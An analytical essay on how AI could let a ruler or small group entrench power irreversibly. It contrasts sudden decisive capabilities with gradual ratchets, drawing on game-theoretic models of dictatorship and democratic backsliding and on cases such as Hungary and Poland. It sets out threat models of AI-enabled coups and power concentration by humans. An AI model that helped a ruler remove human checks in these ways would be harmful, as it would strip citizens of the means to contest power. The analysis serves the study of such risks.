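# Sharp Thresholds and Gradual Ratchets in AI-Enabled Political Entrenchment

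## Two pictures of how rule could become irreversible

Political entrenchment is a hold on power that others can no longer contest or reverse by means available to them. Few rulers have ever achieved it. Voters remove leaders, generals depose them, and strikes and tax revolts make countries ungovernable. His own inner circle can still oust a dictator who suppresses every protest. Some researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could let a ruler or a small group escape these threats, because AI may come to do the work of the people whose cooperation governments have always needed.

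Those researchers disagree about how rule would become irreversible. In one picture, somebody suddenly gains a single decisive capability, such as armed forces that need no soldiers, and from then on nobody can remove them. In the other, courts, civil servants, unions and taxpayers each lose a little influence over the government year after year, with no single turning point, and by the time people want that influence back, they have no way to regain it.

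### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler's orders take effect only because other people carry them out. The political theorist Gene Sharp built a general account of power on that observation in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990). He lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, meaning the subjects' belief that the ruler has a right to command; the number of people who obey and help; their skills and knowledge; habits of obedience and shared beliefs; material resources such as money and transport; and sanctions, the punishments a ruler can inflict. Other people supply or operate all six. Even sanctions have to be inflicted by police and soldiers, and something besides fear of punishment has to keep them obeying the ruler.

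Anyone in that chain may refuse. A check is any person, group or institution whose refusal or opposition can stop a ruler's action. Checks include supreme courts and parliaments, but also a tank crew that refuses to drive into a crowded square and a payroll office that refuses to pay tank crews.

Rulers' dependence on their subjects' cooperation has never guaranteed freedom. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and all of those countries' governments run on human labour. Sharp's explanation was that refusal hurts a ruler only when many people refuse at once and keep refusing under repression. To do that, they need organisations of their own, such as unions, churches, parties or town councils. Where a ruler has broken those organisations,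 the police can deal with objectors one by one.

Another, slower effect works through bargaining. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly for the claim that states extended political rights and became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state that wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has reasons to educate people and give them a say. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them, but even the richest oil monarchies still rely on human guards.

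AI matters here because it may replace people, where earlier tools mostly made them more productive. A soldier with a better rifle or a clerk with a faster filing system could still refuse to obey. If a machine does the whole job, refusal stops nothing, and the ruler has less reason to pay, persuade or placate the person who used to do it. Sharp wrote that noncooperation frustrates rulers in proportion to how many people disobey, how many institutions join them, and how far the rulers depend on both. Resistance movements try to increase the number of people and institutions that disobey, but AI would reduce the rulers' dependence on them. It would also break the link Sharp assumed between how closely a government wants to control people and how many helpers it needs.

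Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company wants its model Claude to behave, says that people who tried to seize or entrench power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. It warns that advanced AI could make all of them unnecessary. To show how many people large undertakings have required, 80,000 Hours cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which takes 1.5 million to run. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that labour is an unusual asset because nobody can confiscate it. A state can imprison workers, but that does not give it their labour.

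This argument requires AI to be able to do most or all of the work that matters. Hadshar said in the same interview, recorded in December 2025, that if AI stayed permanently at its level then, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Headcount is also a poor measure of how much a check has weakened, because the check depends on who is indispensable. An army could automate nine posts in ten and still depend on the few technicians who keep the machines running.

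The other condition is that the machines obey. Replacing a soldier who might refuse with a system that might also refuse removes much less of the check on a ruler. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required, and to withhold its help even when the request comes from Anthropic. A company's statement of intent cannot establish whether such refusals would survive a determined ruler who controls the system's training.

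### What counts as entrenchment

Many things that people call concentration of power fall short of entrenchment, so a definition has to separate the two. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including over other people's resistance. It defines the extreme case as a scenario in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes structurally entrenched and "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". A scenario has to satisfy all three parts of this definition.

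*AI-enabled acquisition of power.* The actor has to get ahead through AI. It might have better models than everyone else, more of the chips and data centres that run them, or ordinary access to AI combined with some other advantage, such as a government's existing control of a security service. Stead and Hobbs allow for this to happen at very different speeds. A country or company can build up a lead gradually, pull away quickly if AI systems start improving AI systems, or take control in an instant by hacking, by force, or by building AI that is loyal to a particular person.

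*Disempowerment of the majority.* The actor has to use the advantage against others. It may do so politically (through a coup or a slow dismantling of constitutional limits), economically (by capturing income that used to go to workers), coercively (through automated surveillance and enforcement) or epistemically (by controlling what people can find out and come to believe). A company that holds enormous power but leaves everyone else's rights and livelihoods alone would not meet this condition.

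*Structural entrenchment.* The disempowerment has to last because of how the new order works. Stead and Hobbs name five ways this could come about:

- The ruler stops needing a ruling coalition, the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could otherwise stage a coup.
- Ordinary people become redundant as workers, soldiers, customers and enforcers of the law, and lose the bargaining power that came with those roles.
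- A lead in AI feeds on itself, so that rival countries or companies can no longer mount a challenge.
- AI systems carry a ruler's values forward past the point where death or a change of mind would have ended them.
- Society comes to depend on the AI systems so heavily that switching them off is no longer an option.

The third part separates this subject from the general study of dictatorship and inequality. Many regimes have gathered power, used it against most of their subjects, and then fallen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, argues that concentration of power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who describes such a scenario has to explain why the available means of correction fail. That is a fair test, but many scenarios describe in detail how someone gains power and then simply assume that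 he keeps it.

Stead and Hobbs are writing about global disempowerment. The simpler definition at the start of this section also applies to a single country, where a ruler may be safe from every citizen but still threatened by neighbouring countries.

A hold on power is irreversible here when the people who would reverse it are unable to. It need not be permanent. The ruler could die, retire, lose a war or choose to call an election, or the machines could break, but none of this gives the subjects a way to remove the ruler. The literature mostly hedges in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues write of an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, and Anthropic of "quasi-permanent entrenchment". Some of these other ways for the rule to end might also be ruled out. 80,000 Hours notes that a government of AI systems could preserve a dead leader's values, and that a single power ruling the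 whole world would have no foreign enemies. These claims are stronger than entrenchment requires and need separate arguments.

### One curve and three shapes

The two pictures can be compared as rival claims about the shape of a curve showing how the difficulty of removing a ruler changes over time. Difficulty here means how many people would have to act together, what they would have to risk, and how long they would have to keep it up to have a decent chance of success. A ceiling on the graph marks the most that opponents could bring to bear. The ruler is entrenched once the curve rises above this ceiling. Until then, somebody can still remove the ruler, though perhaps with terrible losses.

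No single scale can measure the difficulty of removing a ruler, and it differs from one opponent to another. If the generals could easily depose a president, it hardly matters that street protest is hopeless. The curve therefore has to follow the easiest route still open, and it passes the ceiling only when every route has become too difficult. The ceiling can move too. It falls when opponents lose their incomes, their organisations or their ability to talk privately, so a ruler may become entrenched without growing stronger.

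While governments depend on people to run them, even a regime that looks immovable can fall within months and without warning. Sharp observes that nonviolent campaigns have at times succeeded within weeks or even days, once people lost their fear and officials and soldiers stopped cooperating. Entrenchment would mean, in large part, that such sudden collapses were no longer possible.

In the first picture the curve stays fairly low and then jumps. The jump marks a threshold, a point at which a small further change, or one new capability, makes contestable rule uncontestable. A slow climb also has a last step, since any curve that keeps rising will cross the ceiling somewhere. The jump differs from that step because opponents still had ample means to remove the ruler just before it.

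In the second picture, the curve climbs steadily because of a ratchet, a process in which each step is small and harder to undo than to take. For example, a ministry can replace its inspectors with software in one budget year, but to reverse that it has to find and train new inspectors, perhaps long after the people who knew the job have left. Gradual losses that were as easy to repair as to inflict would not form a ratchet, and the curve would rise and fall as politics changed, as it has in many countries.

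That asymmetry is where the gradual picture is most open to attack. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual accounts of AI catastrophe contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them slide towards disaster without organising, striking or changing their minds, whereas real societies fight over new technologies, and the fights can make a trend branch, reverse or leap. One of the papers Jedlička criticises supports this objection. In Kasirzadeh (2024), *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, citizens resist surveillance, but their resistance leads only to more of it. The paper is less one-sided elsewhere, since its schematic graph of slow decline zigzags to allow for local recoveries. The objection does not refute the gradual picture, but it does mean that anyone who proposes a ratchet needs to explain, case by case, why the opposition fails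 to turn it back.

Kasirzadeh is also the source of the third shape, a steady climb that ends in a jump. The paper contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which happen in one abrupt event, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken a society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper is about catastrophes for humanity, not the rule of any particular government, but political entrenchment can follow the same pattern. A government weakens its courts, its press and the independence of its army over several years, during which opponents can still remove it, but with increasing difficulty. The jump is a final seizure, in which a ruler or group openly takes power beyond legal limits and can no longer be removed by legal means. The same seizure might have failed quickly if tried before those institutions were weakened.

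This third shape makes the other two harder to distinguish while they are happening, because an observer cannot tell from the trend so far whether a jump lies ahead. Afterwards, people will describe a coup or a decline depending on whether they remember only the last day or the whole decade.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar emphasize the sudden route, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize a state. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize the gradual route, which nobody has to plan. They worry mainly that humanity as a whole will lose influence over its institutions, whether or not any ruler gains by it, so their argument bears on rulers chiefly through what it implies about states that no longer need their citizens. Hadshar's later work combines the two pictures.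 She argues that seizures of power, concentrated wealth and the public's declining ability to understand events each make the others easier, and that a seizure may be an intermediate step or the last one. She told 80,000 Hours that she and Davidson still disagree about how central seizures are, though he also thinks the economic and epistemic factors matter.

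## A model of when a ruler can no longer be challenged

Both pictures depend on how other people respond as a ruler grows stronger. They may resist early, when they could still win, or let each step pass until resistance is hopeless. Political scientists have studied this choice in dictatorships using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. They were not studying AI, but one of their models includes a limit on how powerful technology and circumstances allow a ruler to become. This limit helps to distinguish a slow accumulation of power from a change in how much power anyone could accumulate.

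### Allies whose only weapon is a coup

A dictator governs with the help of generals, ministers and party bosses, and he can use his position to gain power at their expense. The political scientist Milan Svolik (2009) modelled this conflict in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. In his model, the allies can deter the dictator only by threatening a coup, because nobody else will enforce their bargain with him. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, note that dictatorships have no independent court to which a cheated ally could appeal. They also report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and that almost half involved the military.

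Coups are dangerous to attempt, so the allies would like to threaten one only when a dictator is really trying to cut them out. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a forecasting paper that draws on Svolik's work, points out that the ruling coalition observes the dictator's decisions imperfectly. When he dismisses a general, for instance, they may not know whether he is punishing incompetence or removing a rival. A coalition that attempted a coup at every suspicion would run enormous risks needlessly, so it lets some moves pass, including some real power grabs.

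Each successful grab makes a later coup less likely to succeed. Suppose that a coup would succeed half the time at first, that each grab lowers its chances by ten percentage points, and that the allies will not risk their lives on a coup with less than a 30 per cent chance. After three unpunished grabs, the chance is 20 per cent and the allies will no longer attempt a coup. The dictator knows this, so he can make his fourth grab openly. Svolik distinguishes a contested dictatorship, in which the allies can still credibly threaten the dictator, from an established one, in which they no longer can. The distinction helps to explain why some dictators fall quickly and others rule for decades.

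Svolik's model also partly addresses Jedlička's complaint that people in gradual accounts never push back. In the model, the ruler's allies do push back and sometimes win, so a dictatorship becomes established only if enough ambiguous moves happen to go unpunished.

Councils, ruling parties and parliaments can help allies hold a dictator to his promises, but not if he is too strong. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which a leader needs two notables to help him defeat challengers. If each notable sees only her own wages, the leader can cheat one and rely on the other. If they can compare notes in a council, both will desert him when he cheats either one. But if the leader is strong enough to have a good chance of surviving with one notable's help, each does better by helping him, whatever he has done to the other, so the council no longer protects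 them. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that power sharing under a dictator lasts only while his allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

Sharing power can also arm a ruler's rivals. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, gives the example of Chad, where a 1979 agreement split the presidency, vice-presidency and defence ministry among three warring parties. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government and had won by 1982. A ruler who foresees this may prefer fighting a revolt now, from a strong position, to bargaining peacefully from a weaker one.

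### Luo's game of power and restraint

In Svolik's model, the dictator's allies have to guess what he is doing. Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, instead assumes that the ruler and the opposition both know exactly how strong the ruler is, and asks whether they could still agree to limit his power. Each period, the ruler controls income worth 1, called "spoils", and divides it between himself and the opposition. Six quantities describe the game.

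- **p** is the ruler's power, defined as the probability that he would defeat the opposition if they fought now.
- **π** is the limit of his power, the highest p he could ever reach. It depends on such things as military technology, geography, infrastructure and logistics.
- **μ(p)** is the probability that the opposition is unable to fight in a given period. It climbs from 0 to 1 as p does, quickly at first and then more slowly.
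- **β** is the probability, in a period when the opposition cannot fight, that the ruler gets an opening to grab more power.
- **k** is the one-off cost that the winner of a conflict pays, measured in periods' worth of spoils.
- **δ** is the weight that both players give to the next period compared with this one.

At the start of each period, both players learn the ruler's power, whether the opposition can fight, and whether the ruler has an opening. The ruler then offers the opposition a share of that period's spoils. If the opposition can fight, it either accepts the offer or starts a conflict, and the loser of a conflict gets nothing from then on. If the opposition cannot fight, the ruler keeps everything. If he also has an opening, he can raise his power to any level up to π.

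The ruler would always rather buy peace than fight, but nobody would believe a promise of future payments. Once the opposition's moment has passed, he will pay nothing until it next becomes dangerous. He therefore has to cover the whole price out of a single period's spoils, and if the price is more than 1, they fight. For a ruler whose power will stay at p, Luo's formula for the price simplifies to:

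S(p) = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − δ)k) / (1 − δμ(p))

The numerator is what the opposition can expect from fighting, which is its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize after costs. The denominator reflects how long the opposition will go unpaid if it lets this chance pass. When μ(p) is larger, that wait is longer, so the opposition demands more now.

The opposition will accept a small payment to keep the peace when the ruler is very weak, because it will soon be able to demand money again, and when the ruler is very strong, because it would almost certainly lose a fight. The payment needed is largest at some intermediate strength, and if both sides care enough about the future, that maximum is more than the ruler has.

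So far, the ruler's power has been fixed. An opposition that expects it to grow has another reason to fight at the first chance, because later chances will be rarer and worse. To keep the peace, the ruler must also compensate the opposition for what it stands to lose by waiting. This extra compensation must be larger if he is likely to seize a lot of power, or to do so soon. A ruler who seeks much more power may therefore be unable to offer enough to prevent a fight, at a level of power where a ruler content with what he has could.

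### What changes as the limit rises

In Luo's model, power sharing means that the ruler could rise to π but stops at a lower level because the opposition would fight if he went further. Whether he stops depends on π. The table shows what happens to a ruler who starts out very weak. Its last column gives illustrative values, calculated from Luo's formulas with μ(p) = 2p − p², β = 0.1, δ = 0.95 and k = 5.

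| Limit of power (π) | What happens | Illustrative range of π |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | The ruler rises to the limit, remains weak, and buys peace | Up to 0.28 |
| Low | The players always share power peacefully | 0.28 to 0.35 |
| Intermediate | They may share power, or may end up in a conflict | 0.35 to 0.53 |
| High | The ruler rises to the limit and conflict follows | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| Very high | The ruler rises to the limit and the opposition accepts it | Above 0.93 |

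Power sharing fails at both ends of the table. A ruler with a very low limit has too little room to grow for anyone to need to restrain him. A ruler with a high limit gains so much by breaking any agreement that he would rather rise to that limit and risk a fight. A ruler with a very high limit also rises to it, but there is no fight, because the opposition's prospects are so poor that he can buy it off whenever it becomes dangerous. Luo calls this outcome peaceful. On the illustrative numbers, an opposition facing a ruler at p = 0.95 can expect less than 0.2 per cent of all future spoils. A country in this state might stay calm for decades without anyone restraining the ruler.

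Suspicion can destroy agreements at intermediate values of π. If the opposition suspects that the ruler is aiming for π, it demands extra compensation that he may be unable to provide. He then expects a fight, so it makes sense for him to prepare by grabbing as much power as he can, as the opposition feared. This can happen even if the ruler merely suspects that the opposition suspects him. Both sides would be better off with any of the available agreements, but neither can safely act as if one were in force.

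Talking helps the ruler and the opposition avoid that trap, but it also makes their agreements looser. Suppose they have agreed on a strict limit and the ruler breaks it. After that single breach, he can propose a laxer agreement, and the opposition has good reason to accept because a war would leave both sides worse off. Because the ruler can foresee this, the strict limit never constrains him in the first place. Luo finds that when the players can always renegotiate, only the least restrictive agreement survives.

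More surprisingly, raising π in the same range can make the ruler *easier* to constrain. An agreement holds only if the ruler prefers stopping to grabbing everything and the opposition is willing to fight over a breach. A higher π makes the first condition harder to meet, because there is more to grab, but makes the second easier. If the ruler could never become very strong, the opposition may prefer to take the money and overlook a small transgression, and he knows it. If he could go much further, the opposition would lose much more by overlooking it, so its threat to fight is believable.

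On the same illustrative numbers, when π is 0.30, the strictest agreement that could hold limits the ruler's rise to about 0.21. When π is 0.40, the limit is about 0.15. By 0.50, his temptation to break the agreement has become the main problem, and the strictest limit rises to about 0.25. More frequent openings for the ruler (a higher β) can also make stricter agreements possible, for the same reason. This offers little reassurance, because the effect disappears once π is too high for any power sharing, and the strictest agreements exist only where conflict is also possible.

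### How quickly the opposition's chances disappear

In this game, a simple measure of how contestable a ruler is in any period is the probability that the opposition can fight and would win if it did. The opposition can fight with probability 1 − μ(p) and, if it fights, wins with probability 1 − p, so the measure is (1 − μ(p))(1 − p). With the illustrative choice μ(p) = 2p − p², 1 − μ(p) equals (1 − p)², so the measure is (1 − p)³.

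| Ruler's power (p) | Opposition can fight | It would win | Both, in a given period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 period in 4 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 1 period in 25 | 20% | 0.008 |
| 0.95 | 1 period in 400 | 5% | 0.000125 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance falls to about a sixteenth of its starting value. A further rise half as large, from 0.8 to 0.95, cuts it to a sixty-fourth of its value at 0.8. The curve has no jumps, but someone who looked only at its start and end could easily conclude that the ruler had crossed a threshold.

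Most of the collapse comes from the wait for an opportunity. An opposition that fought at its first opportunity would still win one time in twenty against a ruler at p = 0.95. But if a period is a month, that opportunity comes about once every 33 years, which is longer than most generals' careers. The exact figures depend on the choice of μ, but any μ that meets Luo's conditions puts the product below (1 − p)², which is 0.0025 at p = 0.95.

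The two pictures of entrenchment correspond roughly to the two quantities p and π. A ratchet raises p, the ruler's chance of beating his opponents, a little each time he replaces a commander, closes a newspaper or splits a rival party. A decisive technology raises π, the most that any number of such steps could achieve. Luo does not draw this contrast, but it follows from how the game works.

If π is 0.8, a ruler can purge as many people as he wants and will still lose one fight in five, perhaps because his army has to recruit from the population it represses. Only a change in technology or circumstances can raise π, and automated forces are an obvious example. Such a change would not help him immediately, because p stays the same until he has the new forces working, but it would give his opponents a reason to fight before then. The period between the invention and its use could therefore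 be unusually violent, and it would also be the opposition's best remaining chance.

Climbing slowly is risky for the ruler too. In Luo's game he changes his power at most once and can move directly to the level he wants, so a weak ruler with a very high limit can jump over the range in which he could not keep the peace. On the illustrative numbers, a ruler who had to stop at p = 0.5 on the way would have about a 77 per cent chance of facing a fight before his next opportunity to move. A successful ratchet through that range needs some reason why opponents do not act in time, and Svolik's account supplies one, which is that they cannot tell which moves are power grabs.

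Some technologies would fit neither description neatly. Surveillance that stops organisers from meeting might leave the ruler no stronger in a fight, but would make fights rarer. If the opposition to a ruler at p = 0.5 could act in only one period in twenty instead of one in four, its chance of being able to fight and winning in any given period would fall from 0.125 to 0.025, even though p and π stayed the same.

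### Where the model stops short

In Luo's model, the opposition is a single player with no internal disagreements. Svolik (2012) treats a dictator's conflict with the masses and his conflict with the elites as two separate problems, and neither group is united in practice. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that elites who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even where he shares power widely. A divided opposition could become harmless well before p reached the levels in the table.

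Division can also hurt the strongest person. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin in which any group can eliminate the others if its combined strength is greater. Suppose four people have strengths 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest could overpower any two of the others, so neither of them would be safe in a group of three with him. The three weaker people are safe together because none of them can beat the other two, so they combine their strength of 12 against his 10 and remove him. Acemoglu and colleagues liken this to the Soviet leadership's elimination of Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief, after Stalin's death. A model that represents the ruler's power as a single number cannot account for such cases.

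Both players in Luo's game also know p exactly. Real rulers and opponents learn how strong they are partly by fighting, and they can be badly wrong. An opposition may give up against a regime that was close to collapse, or rise against one that was never in danger.

The limit π is set outside the game and stays fixed during it. Luo compares societies with different limits, so any conclusion about a limit that rises during a reign is an inference from those comparisons. But a ruler, his opponents or foreign governments can fund research into better weapons. If power helps a ruler raise his own limit, p and π are no longer separate, and a ratchet could produce the decisive technology. Papazyan (2026), using a different framework based on contests, is more pessimistic than Luo about restraint in general, and finds that ordinary incentives to accumulate power lead to authoritarian and oligarchic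 trends that do not correct themselves.

The model describes an autocracy with no courts, elections or strikes, where the opposition can challenge the ruler only by force. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that individual executives concentrate authority gradually in both democracies and dictatorships, so some of the model's logic may also apply to democracies. Its numerical results do not, because a president who still has to win elections can lose office without a fight. Luo and Adam Przeworski have modelled elected incumbents separately, with electoral advantage in place of force.

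## Deliberate removal of checks in small steps

An elected leader can rarely beat the opposition by force, but may be able to change the rules under which the opposition could win. Backsliding happens when an elected executive removes constraints on their own power. In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) ask how a series of small steps can end in catastrophe when the people it will harm could have resisted earlier. Svolik's answer for dictatorships was that a ruler's allies cannot tell a power grab from an ordinary decision. The same confusion helps elected leaders. A step may also do too little harm to be worth fighting, and many voters may prefer the leader to anyone who could replace him.

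### When a step is too small to fight

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) fits ten formal models of backsliding into one framework with an incumbent, an electorate and a "restrainer", who might be a judge, an opposition leader or a senior member of the incumbent's own party. The incumbent attempts some amount of subversion, ρ. The restrainer can let the attempt pass or oppose it at a cost c. If the restrainer opposes it, the attempt fails with probability q. A successful attempt gives the incumbent authority to impose more extreme policies, a better chance of staying in office after losing the voters' support, or both.

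The restrainer has reason to oppose a step only if the harm it would do her, multiplied by the probability that opposition works (q), is greater than what she would lose by opposing it (c). In the framework, her harm is the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one she wants. Suppose that a president wants to move policy ten units away from the restrainer's preferred position, that opposition works half the time (q = 0.5), and that the restrainer loses 10 by opposing (c = 10), measured on the same scale as harm.

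| What the president attempts | Harm added | Harm prevented by opposing, on average | Cost of opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten units at once | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| First of ten one-unit steps | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Fifth step | 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Tenth step | 19 | 9.5 | 10 |

She would fight the whole programme if it came as a single bill, but she never finds one of the ten steps worth fighting.

Knowing that more attempts are coming may not help her. Suppose she cares only about where policy ends up, and the president will make ten attempts whether or not earlier ones succeed. If she opposes one attempt and blocks it, he ends up at nine units instead of ten, which reduces her harm by 19. The average reduction is 9.5, still less than the cost of opposing the attempt. If she opposed all ten, she could expect harm of 27.5 and costs of 100, a total of 127.5, compared with 100 if she did nothing.

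The calculation changes if one defeat would end the whole programme. Opposing even the first step would then prevent 50 on average. Opponents can gain by agreeing in advance on a line they will all defend, and a limit on presidential terms is an unusually clear one. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, reports that fights over term limits were pivotal in ousting presidents in Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Zambia. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua set the limits aside.

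The framework holds q fixed, but many real steps are aimed at the restrainer herself. If every successful step in the example also lowered q by 0.04, q would be 0.1 after the tenth. She would then fight only a step that did more than 100 units of harm, which is more than all the harm the president had done by then.

Voters also have to guess what a leader intends. In a model by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg that Grillo and colleagues review, an incumbent who wants to reform an institution may be an "ideologue", who only wants the policies the reform allows, or a "closet autocrat", who wants power for its own sake. Both may propose the largest reform voters will tolerate, so voters cannot tell from the proposal which type they face. Voters tolerate more when they think closet autocrats are rare, and Grillo and colleagues infer that this may make established democracies more vulnerable.

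The public can't fully rely on warnings from the opposition, because opposition leaders stand to gain office if the public rises against the government. In Miller (2021), another model in the review, a public that mobilises readily can make democracy less stable, because opposition leaders are tempted to raise false alarms and an incumbent who expects an uprising anyway has less reason to follow the rules.

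### How voters lose the chance to change their minds

The voters in Luo and Przeworski's model value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader when a better one comes along. In each period, the incumbent can subvert democracy to increase φ, the probability that he would stay in office even if voters rejected him. φ starts at zero and never falls, and each act of subversion raises it to a random value between its current level and 1.

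The incumbent's policies are some distance from what voters want. In each period, the challenger wants exactly what voters want with probability γ. Otherwise, the challenger is an extremist on the other side who is worse for voters than the incumbent. When an incumbent who is subverting democracy faces an extremist, voters have to choose between better policy now and a better chance of replacing him later.

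If the incumbent is close to the voters, or good challengers are rare, the voters keep him even though they can see what he is doing, because the ability to replace him is worth little to them. He therefore subverts democracy at every opportunity. Suppose that each new value of φ, the probability that voters are unable to remove him, is equally likely to fall anywhere between the old value and 1. Each act of subversion then halves, on average, the voters' remaining chance of being able to remove him. After five acts, that chance averages about 3 per cent. Voters who turn against him at that point will probably be unable to remove him, because of steps they consented to.

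An unpopular incumbent does the same for a different reason. If his positions are far from the voters', or good challengers are common, voters expect him to keep subverting democracy and reject him even when the alternative is an extremist. Restraint would gain him nothing, so manipulation is his only hope of staying in office. Opponents have by far their best chance of removing him at the first election. On the same illustrative assumption, an incumbent who subverts before each election and always loses the vote has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the first. If he gets that far, his chance of surviving rises to 83 per cent at the second election and 93 per cent at the third.

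Luo and Przeworski call the popular leader's route "populism" and the unpopular leader's "polarization". Some evidence for the polarization route comes from governments that were already authoritarian. Democratic Audit's *When authoritarian leaders start feeling insecure, nobody wins* (2016) reports that backsliding becomes 58 per cent more likely after elections in which the opposition gains ground, and its examples include Zimbabwe after 2000.

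In Luo and Przeworski's model, democracy can last when challengers are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to voters. Voters are then willing to remove the incumbent, and the threat of losing office works as a deterrent. Even so, voters have to let more appealing incumbents gain some security in office.

### Why a court may keep granting more authority

*Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) models a gradual power grab in which the court never strikes down a president's claim to more authority. Courts might seem better placed than voters to stop such a grab, because they have expert knowledge of the law and don't need to win elections. In the model, the president's authority lies between 0 and 1, and the president can claim more in each period. If the court upholds a claim, no later court can take that authority back. Striking down a claim would keep the president's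 authority at its present level forever.

In a model by Howell and colleagues, a court wants the president to have limited authority in normal times but more in a war, a natural disaster or a deep slump, and it cannot predict when one will come. If the court strikes down a new claim of authority, it will have no way to grant emergency powers later. It therefore upholds any claim small enough to do almost no harm today. A president who understands this never asks for too much, so the court upholds the next claim too. Howell and colleagues prove that the president's authority eventually reaches the maximum in every equilibrium, even though the court can foresee this.

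Authority grows faster in emergencies, when the court will accept larger claims. It can also grow faster after a period of restraint, because the court worries more about emergencies when the president still has little power. Elections prevent the outcome only if incumbents are unusually likely to lose, since presidents then hesitate to create powers that their opponents will soon inherit.

Part of this ratchet comes from the model's assumptions. Real courts do overturn their own precedents, and Howell and colleagues deliberately leave out legislatures, parties and public opinion. They also assume that extraordinarily severe emergencies are possible, though perhaps very rare. If the court gives each period nine-tenths of the weight of the one before, the worst emergency has to shift the court's preferred level of authority by more than ten times the whole scale from 0 to 1. A court that feared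 only ordinary crises might resist the president's claims. But Howell and colleagues find that the court behaves in much the same way under the softer assumption that a rejected president may later make smaller claims.

### What happened in sixteen countries

In *Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied sixteen countries where elected governments had weakened democracy, including Zambia, Bolivia, Poland and the United States. They used expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) to track the independence of the highest court, the freedom of civil society groups, media censorship, and the autonomy of the bodies that run elections. All four ratings fell in thirteen of the countries. In seven countries, including Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela, the ratings took a decade or more to reach their lowest point.

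Haggard and Kaufman argue that moving in small steps helps a leader because each step makes the next one easier. A government that controls the courts can more easily attack the press and, once it controls the press, tilt elections. People also judge each measure against the situation just before it, so abuses that would once have caused an outcry come to seem normal.

Hungary shows both effects. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a large enough majority in 2010 to amend the constitution, which it did in 2011. It then used ordinary laws to tighten its control of the judiciary and force judges to retire. It redrew electoral districts and withdrew state advertising from commercial media. It also gave votes to ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, who tended to support it, while making it harder for Hungarians elsewhere abroad to vote. The government did not need to imprison journalists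 or beat up protesters, and the monitoring organisation Freedom House rated Hungary "Free" until 2019.

In Russia, even specialists misread the early steps. Vladimir Putin's government forced the main independent television channel under the control of a state-owned company in 2000 and 2001, and then reduced the power of regional governors. Many people thought Putin was restoring order after the chaotic 1990s. Haggard and Kaufman quote the political scientist Michael McFaul, later the US ambassador to Moscow, who wrote in 2001 that no important group yet had much incentive to abandon elections and the constitution. As late as 2004, Daniel Treisman and Andrei Shleifer argued that abuses in Russia were no worse than in other middle-income countries.

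The sixteen cases cannot show how often small steps succeed, because Haggard and Kaufman selected countries where democracy had declined. They also say that firmer conclusions about the effect of small steps would require studying more closely when each measure was taken. Kaufman later added a comparison with thirteen countries where leaders with doubtful commitment to democracy took office but failed to erode it. Even small steps are hard for a leader who cannot pass laws, and in ten of the thirteen countries the governing party never had a majority in the legislature. Among 22 countries that did backslide, only the governments of Brazil and Ukraine lacked one.

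### What makes a step hard to undo

Poland is the clearest example of appointees outlasting the government that chose them. The Law and Justice party lost power in 2023 after eight years in office, but its appointees remained on the Constitutional Tribunal and the council that oversees judges. They blocked the new government's attempts to restore civil liberties and enforce the rulings of European courts. The party also kept enough seats in parliament to prevent constitutional changes, and in 2025 a candidate it supported won the presidency, which carries a veto. A government in this position can wait for its predecessor's appointees to leave, or it can remove them by breaking the same norms its predecessor broke.

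Changes to electoral rules can help the party that made them keep them in place. A party that redraws districts in its own favour wins more seats, which it can use to block any further redrawing. The change is especially hard to reverse if repeal needs a two-thirds majority, because the party can lose an election and still block the repeal.

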